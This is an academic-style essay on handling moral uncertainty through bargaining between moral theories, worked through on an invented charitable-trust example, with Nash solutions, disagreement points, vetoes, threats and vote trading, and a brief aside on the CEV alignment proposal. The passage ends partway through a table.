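Followed literally, Proportionality can waste everything. In a case called Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are their shares of her money, Kaczmarek and colleagues score the options as follows:

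- on total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- on anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If each representative spends her half on her favourite programme, the births that one programme adds cancel those that the other prevents. The result scores 0 on both theories, the same as doing nothing. The table gives the scores on total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, in that order, for each combination of choices.

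| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds nets |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian funds fertility | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| Utilitarian funds nets | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each representative does better by funding her favourite, whatever the other does, yet both would rather have nets than the stalemate. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma. A contract gets them out of it. The disagreement point is (0, 0), so the product of their gains is

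(10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*) × (−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*) = 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)²

This is largest when all the money goes to nets. So under the marketplace approach, Jane should split her money in Torn Up but not in Procreation, because only in Procreation can the representatives gain from a deal.

Plant had discussed a similar case and warned that unequal credences may prevent a compromise. If one representative has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer one may prefer to let the other undo a little of her work rather than give up her favourite programme.

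### The trust's deal

The trust uses the coefficients from Procreation, but its credences are unequal. The following arithmetic isn't in any of these papers. Without a deal, F's representative spends 90% of the budget on wishes, and D's spends the other 10% on freeing people from craving. The result scores 9 − 1 = 8 on F and −8 on D.

Plant's warning applies to the full compromise. Spending everything on pain relief scores only 3 on F, so F's representative would refuse at any credence in D below 0.35. A partial compromise is possible, but both representatives would have to move money. If D's representative moved her tenth from the craving programme to pain relief while F's representative still spent 90% on wishes, the score on D would fall from −8 to −8.7, so she would refuse.

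If wishes get *g* and pain relief gets the rest, the gains over the unbargained result are 7*g* − 5 on F and 11 − 13*g* on D. Both are positive when *g* is between 5/7 and 11/13, or about 71% and 85%. This is the same range as in the parliament, because dividing the money 90–10 gets the same scores as a lottery with those odds. The equal-weight Nash product is

(7*g* − 5) × (11 − 13*g*)

which is zero at both ends of the range and highest halfway between them, at *g* = 71/91. So about 78% of the budget goes to wishes, 22% goes to pain relief and nothing goes to freeing people from craving. The score rises from 8 to about 8.5 on F and from −8 to about −7.1 on D. D's representative owned a tenth of the money and has redirected more than a fifth of it, though none goes to the programme she thinks best.

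When credence in D is small, each percentage point of credence moves about 2.2% of the budget away from wishes. If the trust had £1 million and the trustees thought D had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the deal would move £2.20.

D's representative isn't making the kind of threat Bostrom wanted to forbid, though F's representative might complain that she is buying off someone who would otherwise undo her work. D's representative would fund the craving programme even if nobody could pay her to stop, because it is D's top priority. But her bargaining position depends on having that programme to give up. If the law forbade it, she would spend her tenth of the budget on pain relief, and no deal could improve on the result for both sides. Pain relief would get 10% of the budget instead of 22%.

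The next table gives each of the theories that deny desire its authority a credence of 0.1, with F still at 0.9.

| Theory with credence 0.1 | Wishes | Craving | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the object | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Antifrustrationism | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tranquilism | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Stoic view | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| D | 78% | 0% | 22% |

Representatives of antifrustrationism and of the view that value depends on a wish's object would fund wishes themselves. A tranquilist or a Stoic would spend her tenth on the craving programme, and no contract with F's representative would benefit both. Only D is so opposed to F that both sides gain by giving up some of what they want most. D, the harshest of the five theories, therefore moves the most money away from wishes, but it is also the only one whose favourite programme gets nothing. By contrast, tranquilism had no effect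 on the budget under expected choiceworthiness until its stakes were 36 times as high.

### Counting credence once or twice

Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes. In Procreation it is, because the credences are equal. In the trust it isn't. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, the trustees should maximise

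0.9 log(7*g* − 5) + 0.1 log(11 − 13*g*)

and the solution is *g* ≈ 0.83. Wishes get 83% and pain relief gets 17%.

This version counts credence twice. F's representative already owns nine tenths of the money because the trustees find F more likely. The exponents then apply that credence again, which puts the deal nine tenths of the way towards her end of the range. When a billionaire buys a bicycle from a student, nobody thinks the billionaire should get nearly all the benefit of the trade just because she is richer. Kaczmarek and colleagues like the Nash solution partly because it tends to share gains equally. Under that solution, a deal that gives each side 4 (a product of 16) beats one that gives them 2 and 6 (a product of 12).

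The equal-weight version has a defect of its own, which is that splitting a theory into variants changes the deal. Suppose the trustees notice that D comes in two versions, which agree about every budget, and give each a credence of 0.05. Each version now has a representative with a twentieth of the money. They would spend it exactly as before, so the disagreement point stays the same, but the product now includes D's gain twice:

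(7*g* − 5) × (11 − 13*g*)²

This is highest at *g* ≈ 0.76, so wishes lose another two points, although the trustees are no more confident in D than before. With ten versions of D, wishes would get 73%. Splitting F into nine versions with a credence of 0.1 each would have the opposite effect, and wishes would get 83%, the same as with exponents. Exponents would prevent both effects, as they did in the previous section.

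So the trustees must either count credence twice or let the result depend on how they divide views into separate theories. Splitting a theory can do only limited damage, though. F's representative can always refuse to bargain and spend her 90% on wishes, so no number of versions of D could push wishes below 71%.

Lloyd proposes a different way of choosing a deal, called Position Maximin, which avoids both problems in this case. The candidates are the deals that everyone likes at least as much as no deal and that no other deal improves on for everyone. A representative's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of candidates that she likes no better than that deal. The solution is the candidate that makes the least satisfied representative as satisfied as possible. In the trust, the candidates give wishes anything from 71% to 85%. F's representative prefers the top of the range and D's prefers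 the bottom, so the solution is the midpoint, 78%. Adding an identical copy of D's representative doesn't change the solution, because the copy is as satisfied as the original.

Position Maximin also needs only each theory's ranking of the possible deals, so it can handle the uncompromising Stoic whom the Nash formula has to leave out. But it assumes there is a privileged way to measure resources, since the midpoint of a range of hours isn't the midpoint of the same range in hours squared. And a version of D that differed slightly from the others could still change the result, however low its credence, if its representative became the least satisfied. Lloyd adopts the rule only tentatively.

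### Choices that can't be divided

Many moral choices don't involve a budget. In the version of the trolley problem that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man with a heavy backpack into its path, killing him. The bystander has credence 0.1 in a theory on which she should push him and 0.9 in a theory on which pushing him would violate his rights. She can't divide the push in proportion to her credences, and dangling his legs over the track would still violate his rights.

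One solution gives each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. Her chance of winning equals the credence in her theory, and the winner decides. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win. In Trolley they have nothing to agree on, so the man dies with probability 0.1. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

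The alternative is to add the twist from Newberry and Ord's parliament, so that the person takes the option most likely to be drawn instead of drawing lots. She then doesn't push the man. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend the twist by arguing that a theory of how to act should recommend a definite action.

The lottery can also produce a definite answer by itself if it leads to a deal. In another of their cases, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and the water is rising. The decision-maker has equal credence in Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much.

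| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft (saves 10 giraffes) | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft (saves 20 canaries) | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither (saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries) | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both (saves none) | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts, as a literal reading of Proportionality would suggest, kills everything. A coin toss between the two representatives' favourites is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both representatives prefer to block neither shaft, which is worth 16 and 8 respectively, so they agree to do that whoever wins the toss. But if we average the two views' scores, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 12.5 and blocking neither scores 12. Bargaining and expected choiceworthiness therefore lead to different choices even when the two views share a scale.

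Taking the most likely option creates an awkward gap between choices that can be divided and choices that can't. Suppose the trust's money comes in 1,000 equal grants. Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each one, so without a deal about 900 would go to wishes and about 100 to freeing people from craving, much as if the money were divisible. But if the trustees take the most likely option grant by grant, all 1,000 go to wishes. D then has no influence, whereas it would move 22% of the budget if they decided on all of it at once. So the trustees need to know how many choices to consider together, and Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including everything a person can decide on at once.

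### When a representative doesn't mind

Some theories permit many options without favouring any. In Nets or Wheels, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him to donate it to save a child from malaria. He is confident in commonsense morality, on which giving is admirable but optional. He also has some credence in Singer's utilitarianism, on which keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Both theories permit giving, but only commonsense morality permits keeping the money. So if George considers only moral reasons, it seems that he should give, however little credence he has in Singer's view.

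In the marketplace, the representative of commonsense morality is indifferent, so no contract would make her better off and Singer's representative has nothing to offer her. As with any indifferent theory, the Nash formula then gives no guidance. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that George may either give everything or give only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view and put the rest towards the car. Plant likewise suggests that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view would end up giving away around 10% of her money, or perhaps a bit more. This makes morality demanding only for people who find a demanding theory plausible.

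The same stipulation would apply to a desire-denying theory on which nothing the trust funds has any value. If the trustees had credence 0.1 in such a theory, its representative would own a tenth of the budget and not care what happened to it. The trustees could add that money to the wish programme, but they would also be permitted to waste it, which is worse on F and no better on the other theory. Permitting waste goes against the principle that one should make Pareto improvements when one can. George's car is at least good for him, even if it has no moral value, but nobody benefits when the trust wastes money. Leaving out indifferent theories seems better in the trust's case, though it would force George to give everything.

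### Whether credence confers ownership

The marketplace depends on the claim that credence in a theory entitles its representative to a share of the resources. Lloyd argues for this by analogy with economics. Societies never have enough to give everyone all they want, and one response is to give each person a fair share and let people trade. If they are well informed and rational, they trade only when both sides gain. Someone torn between moral theories also has limited resources and conflicting demands on them, so the same solution might work. It would also explain why one theory's representative can't take the other's share. Plant considers letting the more credible theory's representative overpower the other, as strong parties sometimes do, but this would turn the method back into My Favourite Theory.

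The analogy is weakest where it relies on fairness, because we owe fairness to people, not theories. The intuition that Jane should split her fortune may also be less reliable than it seems. Lloyd mentions that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four fifths into stocks, apparently because they spread their money evenly across the available funds. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about ordinary risk. That may be true for Lloyd, but it won't persuade readers whose own intuition fades when they reflect on it.

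Treating credence as property also affects moral inquiry, because anything that changes a person's credences redistributes the property. Plant worries that a representative who expected to lose credence would oppose further study. Lloyd answers that each representative is certain of her own theory, so she expects any reliable inquiry to vindicate her. If an oracle could tell the trustees which theory is true, F's and D's representatives would each expect to get the whole budget, so both would be willing to pay for the answer. This implies that the trustees should consult the oracle, which is sensible, but the reason is odd because at least one of the representatives must be wrong about what it will reveal.

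The stakes also make no difference to a theory's share. If the trustees moved their credence from D to a version of D on which everything mattered a hundred times more, its representative would own no more than before. Lloyd accepts this because he denies that stakes can ever be compared across theories. When people say that killing animals is far worse if animals have rights than if they don't, he takes them to be comparing it, within each theory, with some benchmark such as killing a human. That is a natural reading, but Lloyd admits that he has no conclusive argument against comparisons across theories. If some are possible, the marketplace's shares do not reflect them.

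A more basic objection is that a decision rule is supposed to derive how someone with given credences should use her resources, but the marketplace starts by assuming that each theory is entitled to a share proportional to its credence. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credences determine only bargaining power, and the calculation sometimes produces a proportional split. A defender can reply that every bargaining method must use credences somewhere. Using them as exponents is also an assumption, and it is easier to see why someone with 80% confidence in a theory might give it 80% of the money than why she should give it an exponent of 0.8.

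This reply seems right, but it means that Torn Up can't be evidence for the marketplace, which was designed to give that verdict. Procreation isn't much help either, because if we take its scores at face value, expected choiceworthiness also favours spending everything on nets. The marketplace's remaining advantage, that the trustees needn't know *k*, doesn't depend on the intuition about splitting, but the bargains in the previous section share it. So someone who doesn't already think that a tenth of her credence should control a tenth of her money has little reason to accept the 78–22 budget, because the range it comes from depends on who owned what before the bargaining began.

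## When a small theory gains a veto

Any party to a bargain can refuse any deal, but the effect of refusing depends on the disagreement point. In the moral marketplace, F's representative would still spend 90% of the budget on wishes if D's representative refused every deal. D's representative would be in a much stronger position if the trust did nothing until everyone agreed.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt include doing nothing among their candidates for the disagreement point. Rethink Priorities suggests that a person whose moral views can't agree might be paralysed by indecision and do nothing, which would leave none of the views satisfied to any degree. But a theory that condemns granting wishes is already largely satisfied when the trust grants none.

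### If the trust does nothing without a deal

Let doing nothing score 0 on both F and D, and suppose at first that the trust runs only the wish and craving programmes. A plan's score on D is then its score on F with the sign reversed. D's representative therefore refuses any plan that beats doing nothing on F, and F's representative refuses any plan that beats it on D. The trust can only spend nothing or divide its money equally between the two programmes, which cancel out. This is true however small the credence in D is, so even trustees who were 99.9999% sure of F would achieve nothing.

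Pain relief makes a deal possible because it scores 3 on both theories. If wishes get *g* and pain relief gets the rest, the gains over doing nothing are 3 + 7*g* on F and 3 − 13*g* on D. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the trustees should maximise

0.9 log(3 + 7*g*) + 0.1 log(3 − 13*g*)

At the maximum, 6.3/(3 + 7*g*) = 1.3/(3 − 13*g*), so *g* = 15/91. Wishes get about 16% of the budget and pain relief gets 84%.

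If *p* is the credence in D, and *p* is no more than 0.35, wishes get (21 − 60*p*)/91 of the money. As *p* shrinks, this share rises towards 3/13 (about 23%). It can't go higher, because a plan that gives wishes 3/13 of the money scores 0 on D, and D's representative would rather see nothing happen than accept more. She loses her veto only if the trustees rule D out completely, in which case wishes get everything.

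The table shows the share that goes to wishes under this disagreement point and the two from earlier sections. The column for proportional shares uses the Nash formula without exponents, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do.

| Credence in D | Fallback: do nothing | Fallback: proportional shares | Fallback: each theory's worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 34% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 56% | 43% |
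| 0.1 | 16% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 98% | 97% |
| One in a million | 23% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the fallback is proportional shares, D's influence approaches zero as the credence in it does. A one-in-a-million credence moved £2.20 of a £1 million budget, but it moves about £769,000 if the fallback is doing nothing. Leaving out the exponents would make this worse, because the credences would then have no effect and the whole budget would go to pain relief. The two fallbacks are equivalent in the Procreation case that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, so that case can't show how they differ.

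F can also hold the veto. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another possible fallback, doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Suppose the trustees enjoy granting wishes and would keep doing so without a deal. F's score is then already 10, the highest possible, so F's representative refuses every change. D would have no influence even if the trustees' credence in it were 0.99.

Of the theories that deny desire its authority, only those that score granting wishes below doing nothing can bargain by threatening inaction. Antifrustrationism and tranquilism both score granting wishes above inaction, and at a credence of 0.1 either would let the whole budget go to wishes. The Stoic view scores a plan at −2*g* + 10*q*, so its representative accepts the plan only if the craving programme gets at least a fifth as much as wishes do. She therefore secures at least a sixth of the budget for that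 programme at any credence above zero, and 20% at a credence of 0.1.

### When the small theory's favourite wins outright

So far D's representative has only limited what F gets. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also work out when the Nash solution would give a small theory exactly what it wants. Suppose there are two options, *A* and *B*, and lotteries between them. Theory 1, which the person finds much more likely, favours *A*, and theory 2 favours *B*. If both theories prefer *B* to no deal, the solution is *B* when

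*p*₂/*p*₁ > [(CW₁(*A*) − CW₁(*B*)) / (CW₁(*B*) − *d*₁)] × [(CW₂(*B*) − *d*₂) / (CW₂(*B*) − CW₂(*A*))]

The left side is the ratio of the credence in theory 2 to the credence in theory 1. It is small, so *B* wins only if the right side is even smaller.

The fraction with theory 1's scores compares how much worse *B* is than *A* with how much better *B* is than no deal. It is close to 0 when no deal is so bad on theory 1 that even *B*, theory 2's favourite, is far better. The fraction with theory 2's scores compares how much better *B* is than no deal with how much better *B* is than *A*. It equals 1 if no deal is exactly as bad as *A* on theory 2, and falls towards 0 as no deal becomes almost as good as *B*.

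Suppose that if the trustees can't agree, a lawsuit will ruin everyone the trust has promised a wish, and that this outcome scores −1,000 on F and 0 on D. With wishes as *A* and craving as *B*, the right side is (20/990) × (10/20), or 1/99. At a credence of 0.1 in D, the left side is 1/9, so the entire budget goes to the craving programme, as it would at any credence above 0.01. If the trustees can also fund pain relief, that threshold rises only to about 0.018.

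This can't happen when the disagreement point is each theory's worst score. CW₁(*B*) then equals *d*₁, so theory 1's gain from *B* is zero, which makes *B*'s product of gains zero.

This is why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining approach more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but not immune to it. Multiplying all of a theory's scores can't make it take over, but a disagreement point that puts the more credible theory in a weak enough position can. They say it is unclear whether the condition holds in realistic cases, since no single choice of disagreement point is compelling. They add that a weak bargaining position explains the result but doesn't make it more acceptable to someone who objects to fanaticism.

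A small theory can also come close to winning outright. If having no deal is much better by that theory's standards than the likelier theory's favourite option, the requirement that nobody do worse than with no deal excludes every option near that favourite, as with the trust stuck at 23%. Strictly speaking, this isn't fanaticism, because it doesn't depend on the stakes being enormous under D, but trustees who are nearly certain of F probably won't find that reassuring. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining resists fanaticism because every party must find the outcome acceptable, but that requirement also lets D's representative block the wishes.

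She can do so only because F and D conflict. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman called Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. She reasons that even a tiny chance of so much suffering outweighs everything else, and devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. If she used bargaining instead, with doing nothing as the fallback, the insects' representative would gain nothing from a veto, because spending money on people doesn't harm insects, at least if the two causes are independent. If the good done rises in proportion to the money, the Nash formula gives insects a share of the money equal to Heiyau's credence that they matter.

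### Absolute prohibitions

Some moral theories forbid certain acts absolutely. Let P be a theory that forbids the trust from ever granting a wish and permits everything else. A plan scores 0 on P if it spends anything on wishes and 1 if it doesn't. The trustees have credence 0.1 in P and 0.9 in F.

If the fallback is doing nothing, P's representative already has a score of 1, the highest possible. She refuses any plan with even a slight chance of granting a wish, so the best F's representative can get is to spend the whole budget on pain relief. She therefore has a complete veto at any credence above zero. D's representative would accept a few wishes in return for enough pain relief, but the trust has nothing to offer P's representative that would make her accept any.

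If the fallback is each theory's worst score, P has much less power. Dividing the money would certainly break the prohibition, so any compromise has to be a lottery. Suppose the lottery spends everything on wishes with probability *x* and everything on pain relief otherwise. The gains are then 13 + 7*x* on F and 1 − *x* on P, and the solution is *x* = 5/7. The trust therefore has a 71% chance of breaking an absolute prohibition. If the trustees simply choose the more likely option instead of drawing lots, they are certain to break it.

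A moral parliament gives prohibitions no special force either. In Newberry and Ord's example of Kira's dinner, one theory forbids eating pork, but its 20 delegates have only one vote each.

A theory can gain influence by condemning an act more harshly, even if it doesn't forbid the act absolutely. Suppose D scored wishes at −60 instead of −10, with its other scores unchanged. This differs from multiplying all of D's scores by the same number because it makes wishes worse relative to pain relief. With worst scores as the fallback, wishes still get 71% of the budget. If the fallback is doing nothing, they get nothing at a credence of 0.1. With that same fallback and a score of −1,000, they could never get more than 0.3%, even if D were almost certainly false. So although scale invariance prevents a theory from gaining power by multiplying all its scores, a fallback of inaction gives it more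 power when it scores a single act much lower.

The scores for P also imply that a 50% chance of breaking the prohibition is exactly half as bad as breaking it. Many absolutists think it wrong to run any such risk, like the Stoic who won't risk virtue for comfort at any odds. Their view doesn't fit the model, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that they don't know how to adapt the model to it. Greaves thinks the serious problem is with theories whose structure conflicts with expected utility, rather than with all non-consequentialist theories, which judge acts by more than their results. A theory with prohibitions can therefore take part in the bargain if it includes a way to compare different chances of breaking them.

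One could replace the prohibition with a very large negative number. Szabo and colleagues do this for their firefighting robot, and say the number stands for the force of an obligation. They take the idea from threshold deontology, which holds that obligations are very strong but not absolute. But they also mention the ban on torture in international law, which no state may break, even to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence. No finite number can represent such a ban. A trustee who used one would be bargaining for a more flexible theory than the one she has credence in.

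### Threats

In the lawsuit example, F's weak position was bad luck, but a bargainer might also create such a position on purpose. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on how threats work, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

By Nash's formula, Alice asks for too little. Without the threat, each of them would have $10,000 if they failed to agree, and neither could gain except at the other's expense. If the threatened outcome becomes the disagreement point, failing to agree leaves Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. They have $20,000 between them as long as she doesn't press the button, so a deal gains them $10,500 in total. The Nash solution divides this gain equally, so Bob keeps $5,250 and pays Alice $4,750.

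The same tactic would work in the trust. Suppose D's representative could commit to wrecking the trust's past work if no deal is reached, and doing so would score −40 on F and −1 on D. If the original fallback was doing nothing, the threat would cut wishes from 16% of the budget to nothing, and all the money would go to pain relief. If carrying out the threat scored −1,000 on F instead, the whole budget would go to the craving programme.

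Rethink Priorities asks whether theories should be allowed to extort one another and, if not, how to formally prohibit it. A ban is easier to justify for theories than for people, because a theory has no reputation to protect, whereas a person might carry out a threat against her own interests to protect hers. Wrecking the trust's past work is worse according to D than doing nothing, so a trustee who believed D would have no reason to do it once the negotiations had failed. We could therefore stipulate that the disagreement point includes only what each theory would recommend if there were nobody to influence.

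This rule excludes bluffs and spite, but not a party who sincerely wants to do what the others dread. The problem has come up in discussions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, people's representatives negotiate as in a moral parliament, and if they fail to agree, a lottery picks one person to decide everything. Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that this gives a lot of extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake. In a note quoted in the discussion of Cederborg's post, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point.

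A commenter there suggests a smaller example, with five people, two goods (cake and spanking), and one sadist among the five. The sadist has a one in five chance of winning the lottery, so the other four have a reason to accept a little spanking for certain to avoid the risk of a lot. Without anyone making a threat, the sadist gets a better deal than someone who only wanted cake, because the others have more to fear from losing the lottery to a sadist.

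Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. One participant in the debate over Cederborg's post proposes a stricter rule, which forbids any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to being there and so gives each person a veto. Neither remedy is easy to apply to moral theories. A person can object to what others want to do to her, but the only thing the trust can do to F or D is fund the wrong programme.

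A ban on extortion also needs a baseline, because we can't say that D's representative is threatening to make things worse without saying worse than what. If the baseline is doing nothing, even her sincere plan to spend a tenth of the budget on the craving programme counts as extortion, since it leaves F worse off and she is compensated for giving it up. If the baseline is that each representative spends her own share, the same plan is a legitimate use of hers. So we can't use the ban to choose a disagreement point, because we need one before we can identify a threat.

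### Arguments for a veto

A veto protects small theories from the majority, whereas Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery protects them only when a compromise is available. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on how an AI might combine many people's wishes, explains why majority rule is less dangerous in ordinary politics. A government can't usually start oppressing 49% of the population without difficulty or risk, and a narrow majority that barely cares about persecuting the rest won't vote for it if that would start a civil war. An AI powerful enough to enforce the majority's wishes might face no such resistance. The trustees would face none if they ignored D, because a theory can't resist them.

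The majority argument shows that small theories need some protection, but a share of the resources also protects them, and that protection depends on how plausible they are. Caution is a better argument for a veto. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone who is almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and who could kill one person for a somewhat greater good. It seems reasonable for her to refuse because killing might be wrong whatever the results. If the fallback is doing nothing, her small doubt gives her a veto on killing. But the veto would be just as firm if killing one person would save a million, because the bargain doesn't compare what is at stake on the two theories.

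Caution is most persuasive when an act is irreversible. If the trustees wait a year before granting a wish, they can usually still grant it, and by then they may know more about whether D is true. But they can't wait if someone wants to see a dying brother. Doing nothing is then irreversible, and the veto pushes them towards it.

### Arguments against a veto

Small theories that oppose each other could block everything. Suppose the trustees also have some credence in E, a theory on which relieving pain is bad and the other two programmes make no difference. If the fallback is doing nothing, E's representative refuses any plan that funds pain relief. That leaves the wishes and craving programmes, and F and D can't both gain from any mixture of those. With a credence of 0.001 in each of D and E, the trustees would be 99.8% sure that they should grant wishes and would still have to do the equivalent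 of nothing. Almost any act is wrong on some theory that one can't rule out, so a person who gave every such theory a veto would rarely be able to act.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, has the same problem and also works like a veto. Szabo and colleagues call it extremely vulnerable to fanaticism because it ignores credences. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a theory on which cutting down a tree is as bad as killing many people. Someone who followed maximin would have to spare the tree however absurd she found the theory. In the trust, if we take the scores at face value, maximin gives everything to pain relief at any credence in D above zero.

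Using inaction as the fallback also favors some theories over others. In another case from Rethink Priorities, a growing village needs to clear a forest for grazing, but the forest is the only home of an endangered species of monkey. The decision-maker has credence 0.4 in a theory of justice that would save the monkeys and credence 0.3 in each of two theories that would clear the forest. If she does nothing, the monkeys keep their forest, but many villagers go short of food and some may die. With inaction as the fallback and no way to help both, the theory of justice can block the clearing, and could do so even at a credence of 0.01. This fallback gives a veto to theories that condemn acting but not to theories that condemn failing to act. Choosing it builds into the procedure a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which many of the theories in the bargain reject.

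The Nash solution even gives a theory less when action is more urgent on that theory. Suppose doing nothing scores −5 on F instead of 0, because people suffer when their wishes go unfulfilled. F's representative is now more anxious for a deal, and the share for wishes falls from 16% to 9%.

These objections seem decisive against giving D a veto over the whole budget. A veto over decisions that would permanently exclude a theory, such as writing wish-granting into the trust's deed, is much easier to defend. It would keep the trustees free to change their minds about D later, and they could still grant wishes in the meantime.

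## Trading influence between issues

Trustees who refuse to give D a veto might still let its delegates decide the few questions that matter most on D, if the delegates gave up influence on other questions. Legislators make this kind of bargain when they trade votes. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes a senator with the balance of power who backs several of the government's major bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. Newberry and Ord allow similar trades in a moral parliament. If several decisions come up together, delegates can use their bargaining power on the ones with the highest stakes on their theory and hold it back on the others.

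Plant applies the idea to ordering a meal. A diner has credence 0.4 in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and credence 0.6 in a consequentialist theory that permits both the meat and the salad. She would enjoy the meat more. The consequentialist representative could insist on meat, but would then get no cooperation later, when it might matter a lot. So this representative gives way on the meal, and in return the diner does more charity work than she otherwise would. The other representative won't mind much how the diner spends her spare time if the theory that condemns eating meat includes only a weak duty to help others.

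### When opposed theories can trade

Suppose two theories disagree about two issues. On the first theory, its recommended outcome is worth *a*₁ on issue 1 and *a*₂ on issue 2. On the second, the corresponding values are *b*₁ and *b*₂. A trade can be better on both theories only if *a*₁/*a*₂ differs from *b*₁/*b*₂. If the ratios are the same, both theories imply the same amount of influence over issue 2 is needed to make up for losing influence over issue 1, so every change that is better on one theory is worse on the other.

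These ratios compare stakes within a single theory, so the trustees don't need to know *k*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that a choice has higher stakes in this sense on one theory than on another if it is more important, relative to a typical choice, on the first theory than on the second. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same number doesn't change these stakes.

To trade, the two sides must differ in how much they care about one issue relative to the other, and each must have some influence to give up. A delegate with no chance of winning issue 1 has nothing to trade for influence on issue 2, however little she cares about issue 1.

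### Jenny's two choices

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. On utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but giving the money to reduce extinction risk matters far more. On common-sense morality, giving it to the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters far more. The table scores each combination of choices, first on utilitarianism and then on common-sense morality.

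| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices one at a time, the theories favor opposite options in each, so the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. On average the two tosses score 0 on both theories, but she has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which is terrible on both. If she takes the choices together, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, the solution is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction. Each theory then gets its preferred option on the issue where it has more at stake, and the outcome scores 9 on both.

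### Existing wishes and new wants

The trust could face a pair of choices like Jenny's. Suppose the trustees must decide whether to grant wishes people already have, and whether to advertise in a way that stimulates new wants. On F, both are good, but granting existing wishes matters far more. On one version of D, both are bad, but stimulating new wants is far worse. The scores below come from Jenny's table, with F first, and the rest of the arithmetic is invented for the trust.

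| | Stimulate new wants | Leave new wants alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grant existing wishes | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Refuse existing wishes | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

With credence 0.9 in F and 0.1 in D, deciding the issues separately gives two lotteries, each with a 90% chance of the outcome that is better on F. Together the lotteries score 8 on F and −8 on D. There is a 9% chance that the trust will refuse people's wishes and stimulate new wants, which is bad on both theories, and only a 9% chance that it will grant their wishes and not stimulate new wants.

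D's delegates could give up their one-in-ten chance of blocking the wishes. This would lower the score on D by 0.1 and raise the score on F by 1.9. In return, F's delegates could give up their nine-in-ten chance of stimulating new wants, which would lower the score on F by 0.9 and raise the score on D by 17.1. After the trade, the score is 9 on both theories.

But F's delegates might get away with conceding less. D's delegates would gain from giving up the wishes in return for anything above a 10.5% chance of preventing new wants. Let *y* be that chance, with the trust certain to grant existing wishes. The score is then 10 − *y* on F and −10 + 19*y* on D. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the trustees should maximise

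0.9 log(20 − *y*) + 0.1 log(19*y*)

This keeps rising until *y* = 2, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the trustees should set *y* at 1 and leave new wants alone. In general, the best *y* is 20 times the credence in D, up to a maximum of 1, so D's delegates win their major issue outright once the credence in D reaches 0.05. This threshold equals the share of the total stakes under F that depends on new wants, 1 point out of 20. It doesn't depend on how strongly D condemns new wants, as long as D's delegates would rather win this issue than the other.

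If the disagreement point is a credence-weighted lottery between the theories' favourite packages, F starts from 8 and D from −8. The trustees should then maximise

0.9 log(2 − *y*) + 0.1 log(19*y* − 2)

which gives *y* ≈ 0.29. D's delegates now win their issue outright only from a credence of about 0.2. The table shows the chance that the trust leaves new wants alone. The last column drops the exponents, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do.

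| Credence in D | Decided separately | Together, from worst scores | Together, from the lottery | Together, from the lottery, no exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
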